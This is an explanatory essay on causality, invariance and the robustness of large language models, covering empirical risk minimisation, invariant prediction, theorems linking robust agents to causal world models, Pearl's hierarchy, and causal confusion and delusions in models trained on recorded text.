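# Causality, invariance and the robustness of large language models

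## What robustness, causes and invariance mean here

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Such a model is robust if it keeps working when the situation differs from the one its training data came from, as when a patient describes a familiar illness in unfamiliar words, a legislature amends a statute, or a programmer uses a library that did not exist last year. One tradition in statistics and the philosophy of science links this ability to causes, or more broadly to relations that stay the same from one situation to the next. Current training does not require a model to learn such relations, because it rewards the prediction of recorded text and any regularity that helps prediction will do. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and several of the key words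 have more than one meaning.

### Training as the lowering of an average error

Most machine learning follows one recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Engineers collect n examples, each an input x with a target y, pick a measure of error (the loss), and adjust the model h until its average loss on those examples is as low as they can get it:

minimise (1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Next-token training is a case of ERM. The input is the text so far, the target is the token that followed, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) notes that the loss is 0.01 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Minimizing the average loss makes the training text as probable as possible under the model, so the procedure is also called maximum likelihood.

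Engineers often call a network of this kind a "causal language model", where "causal" means only that it predicts text from left to right. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) describe training as estimating the probability of token t + 1 given tokens 1 to t, without using any later text. The name does not indicate whether the network has learned anything about causes.

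### Environments, shifts and shortcuts

An environment is one of several conditions under which data arise, each with its own distribution. Two hospitals with different scanners are two environments, as are two decades of newspaper text. ERM pools the data from all environments, so larger ones count for more and the record of which environment each example came from is lost. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) consider this a serious loss in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared the popular version shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also destroyed information about what stays stable when the writer changes.

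A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on data from one social media platform and testing on data from another. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a classifier sorts news into local and world and the right label depends on where the newspaper is. A report on a Leeds council meeting is local news in Leeds but not in Lyon, so a rule that uses only the article will mislabel it in one of the two cities, however much training data there is. If the input also includes the newspaper's location, one rule works for both cities. Whether a change counts as a concept shift therefore depends partly on what the input contains.

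Concept shifts often cause errors when a model relies on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines these as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature such a rule uses, which predicts the target in training but stops doing so, or reverses, in other environments. Arjovsky and colleagues retell a common thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand in pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries, but its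 strength varies. That variation suggests the link is a shortcut, and pooling the photographs discards this information.

### Causes and interventions

Putting an animal on grass does not make it a cow. To state such facts precisely, researchers distinguish setting a variable from observing it. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. A causal model combines a graph of which variables affect which others with probabilities, and researchers can use it to calculate the effects of any intervention.

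Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe the standard way to model interventions. A causal model has one factor for each variable, which is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. The product of these factors is the distribution of the data without interventions. Predicting the result of do(X = x) means deleting the factor for X, holding X at x, and keeping every other factor the same. A softer intervention replaces a factor instead of deleting it, for instance by making a variable noisier. In this scheme, many environments are different interventions on one underlying system. But Richens and Everitt name selection bias, which produced the association between cows and grass, as a shift that does not fit naturally into the scheme.

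### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a system of three variables in which each environment sets a noise level, e²:

- X1 is random noise with mean 0 and variance e².
- Y equals X1 plus fresh noise with variance e².
- X2 equals Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. If e² = 9 and we observe that X2 is 10, we should expect Y to be about 9.5, because X2 is a close copy of Y. But if we intervene to set X2 to 10, we should still expect Y to average 0, because the intervention removes Y's effect on X2 and doesn't change X1 or Y.

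Linear regression, which is ERM with squared error as the loss, gives a different rule for each choice of inputs. With X1 alone, the best coefficient is 1 at any noise level. With X2 alone, it is e²/(e² + ½). With both, the coefficients are 1/(e² + 1) on X1 and e²/(e² + 1) on X2. These weights follow because X1 differs from Y by noise of variance e², X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1, and the best mixture weights each input in inverse proportion to its noise variance.

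Only the regression on X1 alone keeps the same coefficient when the environment changes. Arjovsky and colleagues train on two environments, e² = 10 and e² = 20, where the best rules using both inputs have coefficients of roughly (0.09, 0.91) and (0.05, 0.95). ERM on equal amounts of data from the two gives (0.06, 0.94), which puts nearly all the weight on X2, the effect of Y, rather than on X1, its cause.

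At e² = 9, the two-input rule is 0.1·X1 + 0.9·X2, with an average squared error of 0.90. The rule that uses X1 alone has an error of 9, ten times as large. If the last link changes sign, so that X2 equals −Y plus noise, and X1 and Y are generated as before, the same two-input rule has an error of about 62.5. The X1 rule still has an error of 9.

| Rule | e² = 9, as in training | e² = 9, X2 reversed | e² = 0.1, X2 normal |
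|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·X1 + 0.9·X2, left unchanged | 0.90 | 62.46 | 0.81 |
| X1 alone | 9 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Best two-input rule for that situation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column shows a milder change, in which the noise in X1 and Y shrinks but nothing reverses. X1 then predicts Y better than X2 does, and the old rule, which puts most of its weight on X2, does eight times worse than X1 alone.

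Relying on X1 alone limits the worst-case error but gives up much accuracy in the ordinary situation. If the ordinary and reversed situations at e² = 9 were the only possibilities, and one of the two fixed rules had to be chosen in advance, the X1 rule would have the lower average error only if the reversal occurred more than about 13% of the time. Its advantage is that its error never exceeds the noise in Y, while an intervention that holds X2 at a million produces huge errors in any rule that gives X2 real weight. The reversal is a concept shift for a rule that uses both inputs, but no shift for a rule that uses X1 alone.

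### From invariance back to causes

The example starts from known causes and arrives at a stable rule. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reason in the opposite direction. They look for a target's causes among the predictors whose relation to it stays the same across environments. A target's conditional distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when interventions change other variables. This assumes that no intervention acts on the target itself and that the noise in the target has the same distribution in every environment.

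Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for each subset of the predictors, whether a single regression with the same spread of leftover errors fits all the environments. It reports only the predictors that belong to every subset that passes. Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the data with interventions than in the undisturbed data, so the empty subset fails. Once the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, and YPL273W remains a plausible cause.

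In a variant of the three-variable system, the noise in Y has variance 9 in both environments, and the second environment reverses X2 and cuts the variance of X1 from 9 to 4. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y drops from 18 to 13. Any subset that contains X2 fails because the coefficient on X2 changes sign. Only the subset containing just X1 passes, so the method gives the right answer. If the variance of X1 had not changed, the empty subset would have passed too, and the method would have reported no causes. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. This method makes causes identifiable only when the environments differ in ways that rule out the subsets missing a cause.

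The method does not cover the original example, because its noise in Y changes with the environment. This limitation was one motive for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training objective for finding features whose best classifier is the same in all training environments.

Invariance is also broader than causation. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds across experimental conditions even though it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. Some invariances are also useless, since a rule that gives the same answer to every input can be perfectly stable.

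### One rule for everywhere, or a rule that changes

The table above shows two kinds of robustness. The X1 rule is an invariant predictor, a single rule that is the best one for its features in every environment. The bottom row shows adaptation, in which the rule changes correctly when the environment does. After the reversal, the best two-input rule is 0.1·X1 − 0.9·X2, which brings the error back down to 0.90. Adaptation has the lowest error in every column, but it requires information about what has changed.

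That information can be ambiguous. X1 and X2 rise together in the ordinary data and move in opposite directions after the reversal, so the inputs show that something changed even without their targets. But the inputs would look exactly the same if the link from X1 to Y had reversed instead, and the right rule would then be −0.1·X1 + 0.9·X2. Someone who has only the inputs needs other information to tell which link reversed.

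A language model usually gets such information as text. Gupta and colleagues compare two prompts that request a poem on gravitational fields, one for a teenager and one for a physics graduate. A good answer differs between the two, and the model adjusts to the stated audience through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. The sum of two numbers, however, should be the same for both readers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates these two abilities into domain adaptation, which covers in-context learning, retrieval and fine-tuning, and invariant learning. It uses the second term loosely, also applying it to a loss function that only gives more weight to hard examples and doesn't use environments.

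Gupta and colleagues argue that whether a rule is adaptive or fixed depends on what counts as an input. In the three-variable system, as long as X2 keeps its normal link to Y, the formula (X1 + e²·X2)/(e² + 1) gives the best prediction at every noise level. The rule adapts if only X1 and X2 count as inputs, but it is one fixed rule if e² counts as a third. In the same way, including the newspaper's location as an input turned two conflicting rules for local news into one.

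### Four positions

The dispute over what robustness takes has four main positions.

- Richens and Everitt hold that adaptation requires a causal model, because any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned one, at least approximately.
- A second position is that training on recorded text leaves a model confused about causes, and that more text of the same kind does not cure the confusion.
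- Lopez-Paz argues that a high probability is no mark of truth, and that people should judge a model's answers by what stays the same across contexts.
- Against all three stands the view that scale, varied data and context are enough, so that a model trained by plain ERM needs no separate principle of causation or invariance.

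## The case that robustness requires a causal model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often read as a proof that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem proves something much weaker, which a controller could satisfy by doing the same thing in every state. Their own claim, that an agent needs a causal model to adapt well to enough shifts, is stricter and holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

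Earlier theory had left open whether robustness requires a causal model. Researchers had worked out what causal knowledge a learner needs to transfer a prediction to a new domain, but only for learners whose assumptions are all causal. Neural networks also exploit other kinds of regularities, which might be enough for many tasks. Richens and Everitt therefore assume nothing about how the agent makes its choices and reason only from the choices.

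### The decision problem

The set-up has chance variables, a decision and a utility. The chance variables describe the environment, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms. The agent observes some of them, or none, and makes its decision D. The utility U is a number that depends on the decision and on some of the chance variables. A policy is a rule that maps observations to decisions, and its regret δ is what it loses on average compared with the best policy:

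δ = E[U] under the best policy − E[U] under the agent's policy

Classification fits this scheme, with the predicted label as the decision and the negative of the loss as the utility.

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on no other variable. A local intervention might fix the variable at a constant, add 3 to it, or flip a yes to a no. A more general intervention could make Y depend on X in some new way, but that is impossible if Y causes X, because it would create a loop. A list of permitted general interventions would therefore reveal part of the causal graph. The theorems also use mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions with stated probabilities. For example, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of interventions that each add a fixed amount.

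The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and who cannot learn by giving patients random prescriptions. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that has to work out the shift for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

The theorems rest on two assumptions:

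- The decision does not affect the environment. A diagnosis leaves the disease as it was, so diagnosis qualifies. Moving a robot arm does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one decision were best everywhere, an agent could be perfectly robust and know nothing.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent with an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables. For almost all environments, those policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases that have probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn at random. In one such case, a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so the best decision never depends on that variable.

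Theorem 2 relaxes the requirement that the agent be perfect. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for weak effects.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Someone who has the true causal model, including all common causes, can compute the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the decision and the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret of the resulting policies grows in proportion to the error. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 imply that policies with low regret under these shifts can be derived from an approximate causal model, and vice versa.

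### How a bet gives away a probability

The proof relies on finding the point at which a known change in the environment makes the agent switch decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1, and wins one unit if it is right. Another variable, X, causes Y. After the intervention do(X = 1), Y equals 1 with probability 0.8, so a good agent bets on 1.

Suppose a second intervention now forces Y to 0 with probability q, so the chance that Y equals 1 drops to 0.8·(1 − q). The agent should bet on 1 until that chance falls below one half, which happens once q exceeds 0.375, the solution of 0.8·(1 − q) = 0.5. An observer who sees only the bets can work backwards from a switch at q = 0.375 and infer that the agent is acting on a probability of 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

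The same procedure works for other settings of X. Where the agent starts by betting on 0, the observer forces Y to 1 instead.

| Treatment of X | Value forced on Y | Agent switches at q | Implied chance that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 1) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| do(X = 0) | 1 | 0.286 | 0.3 |
| X left alone | 0 | 0.167 | 0.6 |

The first two rows differ, so X affects Y. The third row gives the distribution of X, even though X is not part of the bet. If X equals 1 with probability r, then 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.6, so r = 0.6. The general proof works the same way, starting with the direct causes of the utility and moving to their causes, until it has covered everything upstream.

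An imperfect agent may not switch bets at exactly the optimal point, because near that point the wrong bet adds little regret. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, which puts the observer's estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the permitted regret to 0.1 widens the range of estimates to between 0.73 and 0.89. The observer would not detect an effect of X on Y smaller than this uncertainty, which is why the causal graph recovered under Theorem 2 can omit weak arrows.

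Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables joined by a causal arrow in a random direction. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the recovery method works even when agents make mistakes, but it isn't evidence about what training produces, because Richens and Everitt computed each agent's policy from the true environment and then added mistakes.

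### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe what a robust agent must know, but an agent may be unable to learn it from training. Suppose a learner has unlimited records of X and Y from the undisturbed environment of the betting example. It will find that X = 1 in 60% of cases, Y = 1 in 60%, and both in 48%. These figures fit a world in which X causes Y, but they also fit one in which Y causes X. In that second world, Y equals 1 with probability 0.6, and X equals 1 with probability 0.8 when Y = 1 and 0.3 when Y = 0.

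The two worlds differ when someone sets X to 0. If X causes Y, the chance that Y = 1 falls to 0.3, and the agent should bet on 0. If Y causes X, the chance stays at 0.6, and the agent should bet on 1. An agent that wrongly believes Y causes X wins 30% of its bets when it could have won 70%, and no number of additional records will correct that belief.

Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to transfer predictions to new domains involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. In general, the joint distribution of X and Y does not identify which variable causes the other, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that in almost all environments, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions. The learner needs further assumptions about how causes act, or other data. Unlabelled inputs from a shifted domain can help, for instance, because if an intervention on Y changes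 the distribution of X, Y must cause X. Richens and Everitt's theorem can therefore count against current training as easily as in favour of current models, since no training method can guarantee a robust policy if the data do not identify the causal model.

In the proof, an agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions across many shifts. A giant table that listed the right bet for every q would meet this standard. The proof doesn't show whether a network stores the model in a form that people could find in its activations, or whether it uses anything like a graph when it decides. Richens and Everitt do cite more direct evidence, from a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. A small language model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello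 had formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. That finding comes from looking inside one network, and the theorems don't depend on it or imply it.

The most demanding condition is the range of shifts, because the agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. In the betting example, an agent that faced only do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), and never an intervention on Y, would need to know only that one probability is above one half and the other below. It could believe 0.55 instead of 0.8 without doing any worse. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Such partial knowledge seems to be enough for people. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes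 that humans often act on incomplete and approximate causal models, and that many organisms thrive with little ability to model the world at all.

Low regret is also a stricter standard than steady performance. In the earlier three-variable example, the rule that used only X1 was steady under the reversal, but its error was ten times that of the best rule, so its regret was large. The theorems cover only agents that adapt nearly as well as possible, and many systems that could reasonably be called robust don't adapt that well. Before applying the result to a particular language model, researchers would have to specify the relevant variables and shifts and measure the model's regret across those shifts.

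### From new environments to new goals

Other researchers have since removed several of the assumptions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. Their result covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. Their algorithm for extracting the causal knowledge relies on optimal policies.

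A second line of work considers an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, instead of one that faces many shifts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines each goal as a sequence of up to n steps. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state in full, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every such goal its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

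Their proof also uses bets. The agent can satisfy a goal in one of two ways: either an action leads to a certain outcome at most k times in a run of attempts, or it does so more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. If the action produces the outcome with probability 0.8 and the run has 50 attempts, a good agent changes its bet at around k = 40. By varying k, an observer can estimate the probability p of any transition between states, with an error of at most

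√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.084 when n = 51 and 0.042 when n = 201, so making the goals about four times as long halves it. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate next step can be optimal even if its policy carries no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested agents that did not meet the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee no longer limited the extracted model's error. The model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

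A world model in this sense is a table of what each action leads to, and it contains less information than a full causal model. The table does not generally show which of two features of the same state influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

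*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two bets by flipping a coin and achieve at least half of the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents, whereas the original proof used goals with enormous numbers of alternatives.

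The extension to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. In that case, the agent's best strategy is to choose the right bet and wander at random, and it may reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer instead to what the agent can see, an optimal agent need not know how the world works.

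*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses tests phrased in observations and reaches a more limited conclusion. When the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden worlds can produce the same observable behaviour, so low regret does not by itself determine the transition probabilities. It does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. Nayebi assumes low regret only on average, which is much more realistic than low regret on every goal, and allows for agents that randomise. In fully visible environments, an observer can still recover the effects of actions approximately, but not counterfactuals. If each of two actions works half the time, the agent's behaviour does not show whether the second would have worked on an occasion when the first failed. More generally, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction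 that its tasks never test.

The earlier theorems recover a world model from a policy that takes the task or domain as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes that input, so the agent has only its own history to rely on, and any knowledge it has of the world must be in its memory. This setting suits language models better, since they often have to infer from a conversation what kind of situation they are in.

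### Causality as the way to settle conflicts

A broader version of the claim concerns conflicts between the things people want from a model. In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability as demands that a model's behaviour stay stable under different sets of changes. Maximising accuracy on the training distribution means using every correlation, including shortcuts, which conflicts with robustness. To decide which correlations to keep, a developer must know which ones reflect stable mechanisms, and cannot in general learn this from observational data alone. Binkyte and colleagues grant that ordinary statistical methods may be enough when there is one aim and a narrow range of expected changes, and that some conflicts, such as the one between strong privacy and usefulness, may have no full solution.

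This account of why the conflicts arise is convincing. The evidence that causal knowledge resolves them is weaker, consisting mainly of a reinterpretation of earlier studies and one simulation. The simulation generates 6,000 artificial patients in three hospitals, and the task is to predict who will be readmitted within 30 days. Laboratory results and the hospitals' differing policies both affect readmission. Measurement artefacts also vary by hospital but do not affect it. For the robustness test, Binkyte and colleagues trained on two hospitals and tested on the third.

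The explicitly causal model used the true graph to choose its inputs, and kept the laboratory results and the hospital. Another method, which had only partial causal knowledge, trained on the two remaining hospitals plus four synthetic ones, with an objective that protects the worst-performing hospital. It also used copies of the records with the patient's type of insurance changed. The explicitly causal model ranked first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but the method with partial causal knowledge ranked first on robustness.

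So the method with the full graph was less robust than one with more varied data, and robustness is what Richens and Everitt's theorem is about. This may be because the graph shows that hospital policy affects the readmission score, but not what effect it has in an unfamiliar hospital. In the simulation, policy shifted the score by 0.2 and 0.8 in the two training hospitals and by −0.3 in the held-out one. Theorem 3 avoids this difficulty because its agent knows what the shift is.

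The graph-based model's other wins are also weaker than they look. It was the only model given the hospital as an explicit input, which may account for some of its accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that its design guarantees it a perfect score for explainability. The rival's win doesn't show that graphs are useless either, since the rival had four extra hospitals to learn from.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) uses matched data to compare predictive models that have the correct causal graph with models that do not. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their error outside the training distribution. It helped when part of the state was hidden and when the layout of the environment changed. These results suggest that an explicit graph is useful when it supplies information missing from the observations.

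Binkyte and colleagues class training on diverse data as "implicit" causal integration, so they can still count the rival method as a success for causality. Their definition also covers sparsity, suitable training objectives and interaction with an environment. A definition this wide makes the claim that robustness needs causality hard to refute, and brings it close to the view that varied data are enough. The remaining dispute is over whether developers must choose varied data with causes in mind, or whether varied data they collect for other reasons will work as well.

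## The case that training on recorded text leaves a model confused about causes

In 2022 a group of AI safety researchers argued that scaling may fail to give a model the causal knowledge that robustness requires. By scaling they meant training ever larger networks to predict ever larger fixed collections of data. They expected such networks to suffer from causal confusion, in which a model is wrong about which parts of its environment affect which others. Their argument has four premises:

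- Developers train the model by ERM on a fixed data set, so during training it never acts and sees what follows.
- The data leave out some causes of what the model has to predict.
- The missing causes vary from one environment to another, which produces concept shifts.
- People then use the predictor to choose actions, and those actions create situations unlike the training data.

The researchers concluded that a model trained on recorded text will rely on correlations that fail once it acts. They thought this was more likely to prevent systems that reason with human concepts than to prevent highly capable systems. A model confused about what its goal depends on could be very competent at bringing about the wrong changes.

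### Shorts and ice cream

The argument's main example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines. A model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. On days with shorts, the person buys ice cream with probability 0.90 if it is sunny and 0.25 if it is not. The original argument combines these figures using s, the share of days that are sunny:

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90·s + 0.25·(1 − s)

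This gives 0.77 in a place where 80% of days are sunny and 0.38 where 20% are. With equal amounts of data from the two places, ERM estimates 0.575, which is wrong by almost 0.2 in both. A million more records in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but no closer to either figure. Naming the place in each record would help, as the newspaper's location did, but ERM would still have no figure for a third place.

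The formula implicitly assumes that the person wears shorts equally often in all weathers. It uses the share of sunny days among all days, but when the model's input includes shorts, the right figure is the share among days with shorts, and the two are equal only under that assumption. If the assumption held, shorts would not be a sign of sun, and if weather is the only common cause, any association between shorts and ice cream would be a real effect of the shorts. The model would then not be confused about causes, though the concept shift would remain.

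Suppose instead that the person wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and that shorts have no effect on buying ice cream. The probabilities of a purchase are then as follows:

| Share of sunny days | Days with shorts | Days without shorts | If someone makes the person wear shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Both places pooled equally | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

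The right predictions for a day with shorts now differ by 0.20 between the two places, compared with 0.39 under the original formula. If the person wore shorts only in the sun, the difference would vanish. But acting on the prediction is now more dangerous. In the gloomier place, ice cream is more than twice as likely on days with shorts, so a seller might hand out free shorts to increase sales, but the chance of a purchase would stay at 0.38. The original formula gives the right answer to the seller's question, which is about do(shorts). Dropping its assumption therefore weakens the argument about prediction but strengthens the argument about action.

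One reply is that the causes aren't missing, because a network can infer a cause not recorded in the data if several of its effects appear together. Suppose the records also mention sunglasses, which the person wears on 90% of sunny days and 5% of others, regardless of what else they wear. On a day with shorts and sunglasses, the right prediction is 0.90 in the sunny place and 0.88 in the gloomy one, so the gap almost disappears. With shorts but no sunglasses, it is 0.75 in the sunny place and 0.36 in the gloomy one, so the gap is wider than it was without the sunglasses data. The reply works where the context nearly determines the hidden cause, as when a document includes the town and the month.

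The proponents answered that a model trained on fixed data can guess at hidden variables but cannot learn which guesses are right without labelled environments or interventions. When a critic cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of hereditary factors without observing them, they replied that Mendel had needed to intervene to do so. Their answer is more convincing for action than for prediction. Prediction requires only the right probability given the context, which a model can produce without identifying the hidden variable. To act on sales, the seller needs to know that the weather affects both the shorts and the sales.

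### What observational data leave open

A theorem supports the claim that fixed data cannot settle causal questions. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorted questions into three layers. The first is about association, such as how likely a person is to buy ice cream on a day they wear shorts. The second is about intervention, such as how likely they would be to buy it if someone made them wear shorts. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether a person who wore shorts and bought ice cream would have bought it if they had worn trousers.

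Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved the causal hierarchy theorem, under which data from one layer almost never determine all the answers at a higher layer. As in Richens and Everitt's first theorem, the exceptions have probability zero, in this case under any smooth distribution over causal systems. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every causal system, another one produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

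The two worlds of the betting example were such a pair. Bareinboim and colleagues add a medical one, in which half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The same records would fit a world where the treatment does nothing and a world where a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment but never get it. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first world and raise it to 75% in the second. In another example, the recovery rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who do not, because the doctors choose well who should have it. If everyone took the drug, 25% would recover, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

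The meaning of "almost never" matters because nature need not draw its causal systems from a smooth distribution. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a similar result: substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a set of causal systems that is "meager", or topologically small.

The theorem implies only that some question about interventions stays open, so the data may still answer many others. It also applies only to a learner that makes no assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. If the ice cream records included the weather, and the seller could assume that weather was the only common cause of shorts and ice cream, observation would be enough. The seller could average the purchase rates for sunny and other days with shorts, weighting each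 rate by how common that weather is overall.

The theorem also bears on a reply about compression. Some critics deny that ERM on enough data leaves a model with shortcuts. A network with a low loss compresses its data well, and they expect larger networks to discard shallow patterns, which each take up space, and keep the true causal structure, which accounts for many patterns at once. The proponents found this idea plausible but speculative. A more definite difficulty is that two causal systems that produce the same observations also have the same lowest possible loss, so the data cannot distinguish them. The network can settle on one only through a preference for simpler explanations, built into the network or its training, and the simpler explanation may be false. In the treatment example, the simpler explanation is that the treatment does nothing.

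### Text that reports experiments

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the hierarchy, arguing that systems trained only on observational data, including virtually all current language models, are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning associations. On this view, such a model must be reproducing regularities in its training data when it seems to reason about causes.

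This moves too quickly from the theorem to language models. A model's training text is observational in the sense that the model did not influence the words. But much of that text reports interventions on other things, such as drugs, crops or computer programs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that an experiment still provides interventional evidence to someone who only reads about it. For example, a report of a trial in which a seller gave free shorts to randomly chosen people is evidence about do(shorts). To use it, a model must distinguish it from a report about what people chose to wear. Fokoué allows that "supplementary causal knowledge" would lift the restriction, and reported experiments are a plausible source of such knowledge.

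Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether imitation alone can teach a network to experiment. They trained a network to copy an expert in small artificial systems of five variables. The expert first intervened on each variable to find its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, but in the hardest test systems, changing D was the best way to raise E. In these tests the network carried out its own interventions, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward.

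They then gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, four worked examples of a related task with coloured and textured shapes. In the examples, only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could apply the method to the third feature only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results show that a passively trained learner is not limited to the causal links in its data. However, they come from small systems without feedback loops, where only a few experiments were possible. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and they think hidden common causes remain a problem.

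The same evidence supports another reply, that a model can learn both the causal relation and the spurious one. Next-token training rewards both, since the spurious relation helps to predict stories about summer days and the causal one helps to predict statistics textbooks. Someone who knows that shorts go with ice cream but do not cause it is not confused. On this view, a model's use of a correlation to predict text does not show that it is wrong about causes. The proponents accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, but were less sure that models would apply this knowledge robustly or use it in their internal reasoning. If a network contains both relations, a little more training, perhaps of its last layer alone, might be enough to make it rely on the causal one.

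### Delusions

Training text cannot include the results of the model's own future actions, however many experiments it reports. When a model writes, it predicts each new word from text that includes the words it has already written. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a resulting error they call a delusion, in which the model uses its own output as evidence about the world.

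Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. It learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The right probability is one half. With θ as the position of the prize, the two calculations for box 1 are:

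P(prize | box 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ) = ½

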